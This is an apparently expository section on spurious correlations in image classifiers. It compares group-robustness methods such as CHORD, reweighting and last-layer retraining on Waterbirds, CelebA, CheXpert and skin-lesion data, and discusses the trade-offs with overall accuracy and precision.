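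Recent methods have reduced the loss of overall accuracy on Waterbirds but not eliminated it. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose CHORD, a method that needs no group labels. It uses several pretrained networks, each of which divides every class into images closer to their own class's average and images closer to another's. CHORD then shrinks the differences between the two parts in the features of the network being repaired. If this moves a misplaced image back to its own class, CHORD gives that image extra weight when refitting the last layer.

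The next table compares average and worst-group accuracy, in percent. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3 / 72.6 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 89.8 / 31.2 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 78.9 / 74.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 94.2 / 92.9 | 91.3 / 88.3 | – |
| CHORD | 95.5 / 93.1 | 90.8 / 89.1 | 81.6 / 71.4 |

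CHORD lowered average accuracy by 1.8 points on Waterbirds, 4.8 on CelebA and 8.2 on CheXpert. The comparison with other methods is loose, because their figures are the better of the published results and the researchers' own reproductions. In a control of a kind that *Clarify* lacks, replacing the pretrained networks' splits with random ones of the same size lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 89.1% to 75.3%, so the choice of images clearly matters.

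Average accuracy doesn't always fall, even on these benchmarks. With a vision transformer, CHORD raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 96.6% and worst-group accuracy from 79.0% to 89.4%. Standard training had given this network a lower average accuracy than the ResNet-50, so there was more room for improvement.

### Networks that fit every training image

Reweighting can also have little effect. Under group-balanced weights, a classifier that uses only the background gets both minority groups in Waterbirds wrong, and these carry half the weight, so its weighted training error is 50%. A classifier that uses the bird and misclassifies 20% of each group has a weighted error of 20%, so a small network trained with these weights should learn to classify by the bird.

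A large network can bring both errors to zero by memorising, and the weights then no longer favor either solution. The network has to memorise 240 images if it follows the background and about 960 if it follows the bird, so it should follow the background, according to the memorisation argument that Sagawa and colleagues made in 2020.

In a test on Waterbirds, researchers fitted a linear classifier to random combinations of a fixed ResNet-18's features. With 90 combinations and training images weighted to balance the groups, the error on the worst group was 17.7% in training and 26.6% on the test set. Models large enough to fit every training image had a test error of at least 42.4% on the worst group, though their average error was lower.

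In a simulation, Sagawa and colleagues found that large models did worse than small ones on the worst group only when the spurious feature was at least as informative as the core feature. When they replaced the spurious feature with noise, a large model had the best worst-group result, so memorising alone doesn't explain why large models can do worse.

Discarding majority images worked better than reweighting, but it wastes most of the data. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. A large model trained on such a subset did about as well as a small model trained on all the data, both on average and on the worst group. Average accuracy improves with larger models and more data, but in these experiments good worst-group accuracy required either a smaller model or less data.

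Reweighting can have little effect on a network that has already fitted its training images, so a small drop in overall accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the repair was efficient. Last-layer methods avoid this problem if they refit the layer on images that the network hasn't already fitted. *Clarify* could reuse ImageNet's training images because its CLIP features weren't trained on ImageNet's labels.

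Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, instead train the network on 80% of the training set and refit its last layer on the other 20%. They give image $i$ the weight

$$\mu_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first network gave the correct class, $\gamma$ sets how strongly errors count, and $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for class size. At $\gamma=4.4$, an image whose correct class got a probability of 10% counts about 34 times as much as one from the same class whose correct class got 90%. On Waterbirds, this gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight without using any group labels.

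Adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2$ for moving the last layer $W$ away from its original values $W_0$ limits the damage that reweighting does to majority groups. A large $\lambda$ keeps the classifier close to the original, with its high average accuracy and low minority accuracy, so the user can partly choose how much overall accuracy to give up.

In *Change is Hard*, standard training and reweighting both scored 76.8% on the worst group in ImageNet-9. No background labels were available for this data set, so the methods could only balance classes. The 183,006 training images could be split into nine equal classes of 20,334. If they are, every image gets the same weight and reweighting is identical to standard training. The result therefore doesn't show whether weighting by background would help.

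### What refitting the last layer leaves behind

A last layer can only combine the features it receives. Suppose one neuron responds to the bird plus the background and another to the background alone. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the bird. If the second neuron didn't exist, no choice of weights could use the bird without also using the background.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, offer a way to measure how much refitting can recover. They train networks on clean data and on data skewed by a shortcut, then test combinations of their parts on clean images. Let $E(f,c)$ be the test error, where $f$ records whether the features came from skewed or clean training and $c$ records the same for the last layer. The harm done by the shortcut is

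$$E(\text{s},\text{c})-E(\text{c},\text{c})\;+\;E(\text{s},\text{s})-E(\text{s},\text{c})$$

with s for skewed and c for clean. The last two terms are what a clean last layer can recover, and the first two are what the features have lost. If $E(\text{s},\text{s})$ is 30%, $E(\text{s},\text{c})$ is 12% and $E(\text{c},\text{c})$ is 8%, a new last layer removes 18 of the 22 points of harm and leaves 4.

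In experiments with four kinds of network, no single block of layers accounted for all the harm. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deeper layers by losing core features. Tsoy and Konstantinov used strong shortcuts, skewing 15 of every 16 training images or 127 of every 128, so an ordinary ImageNet network may have lost less of its core features.

If deeper layers discard useful features, a classifier with access to all layers should do better. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, tested this by selecting features from the whole network and fitting a linear classifier to them. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, against 86.0% for last-layer retraining, and the average over the groups was about the same. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was lower, at 90.9% against 92.8%. The selected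 features came mostly from the later layers, so earlier layers seem to help a little on some data sets.

Le and colleagues examined individual neurons in a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. In its training data, colored patches on the skin appear only in photographs of benign lesions. Refitting the last layer switched off neurons that responded only to patches, but some of the neurons it kept responded to the patch when one was present and to the lesion otherwise. This evidence comes from a few heat maps, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate.

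Their group accuracies are also hard to interpret. After refitting, accuracy on malignant lesions was 98.6% with a patch and 85.8% without. A classifier that still took patches as a sign of a benign lesion should do worse with a patch. No malignant photograph had a real patch, so the researchers pasted patches onto some, including photographs used for refitting. The new layer may have learned to recognise pasted patches. If so, refitting replaced one shortcut with another that worst-group accuracy didn't reveal.

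### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure precision, the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it. *Change is Hard* reports that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision on several data sets, and calls this a fundamental trade-off.

The Waterbirds results from Le and colleagues show how last-layer retraining can lower precision. If the groups appeared in their training proportions, 96% of the standard classifier's "waterbird" predictions would be correct, compared with 86% after retraining. Landbirds on land are by far the largest group, so when their error rate rises from 0.4% to 4.4%, the additional false waterbirds outnumber the few additional waterbirds that the classifier recognises on land. On the balanced test set, precision rises by two or three points instead. The effect on precision therefore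 depends on the mix of images, as does the loss in overall accuracy.

For the skin lesions, refitting lowers precision even on a test set where half of each class has patches. Given the group sizes that Le and colleagues list, the refitted model detects about 264 more of the 958 malignant lesions but raises about 345 more false alarms. The share of malignant lesions detected rises from 65% to 92%, while precision falls from about 87% to 67%. This may be a good trade, since missing a cancer is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but overall accuracy counts the two errors equally and falls from 90.1% to 87.4%.
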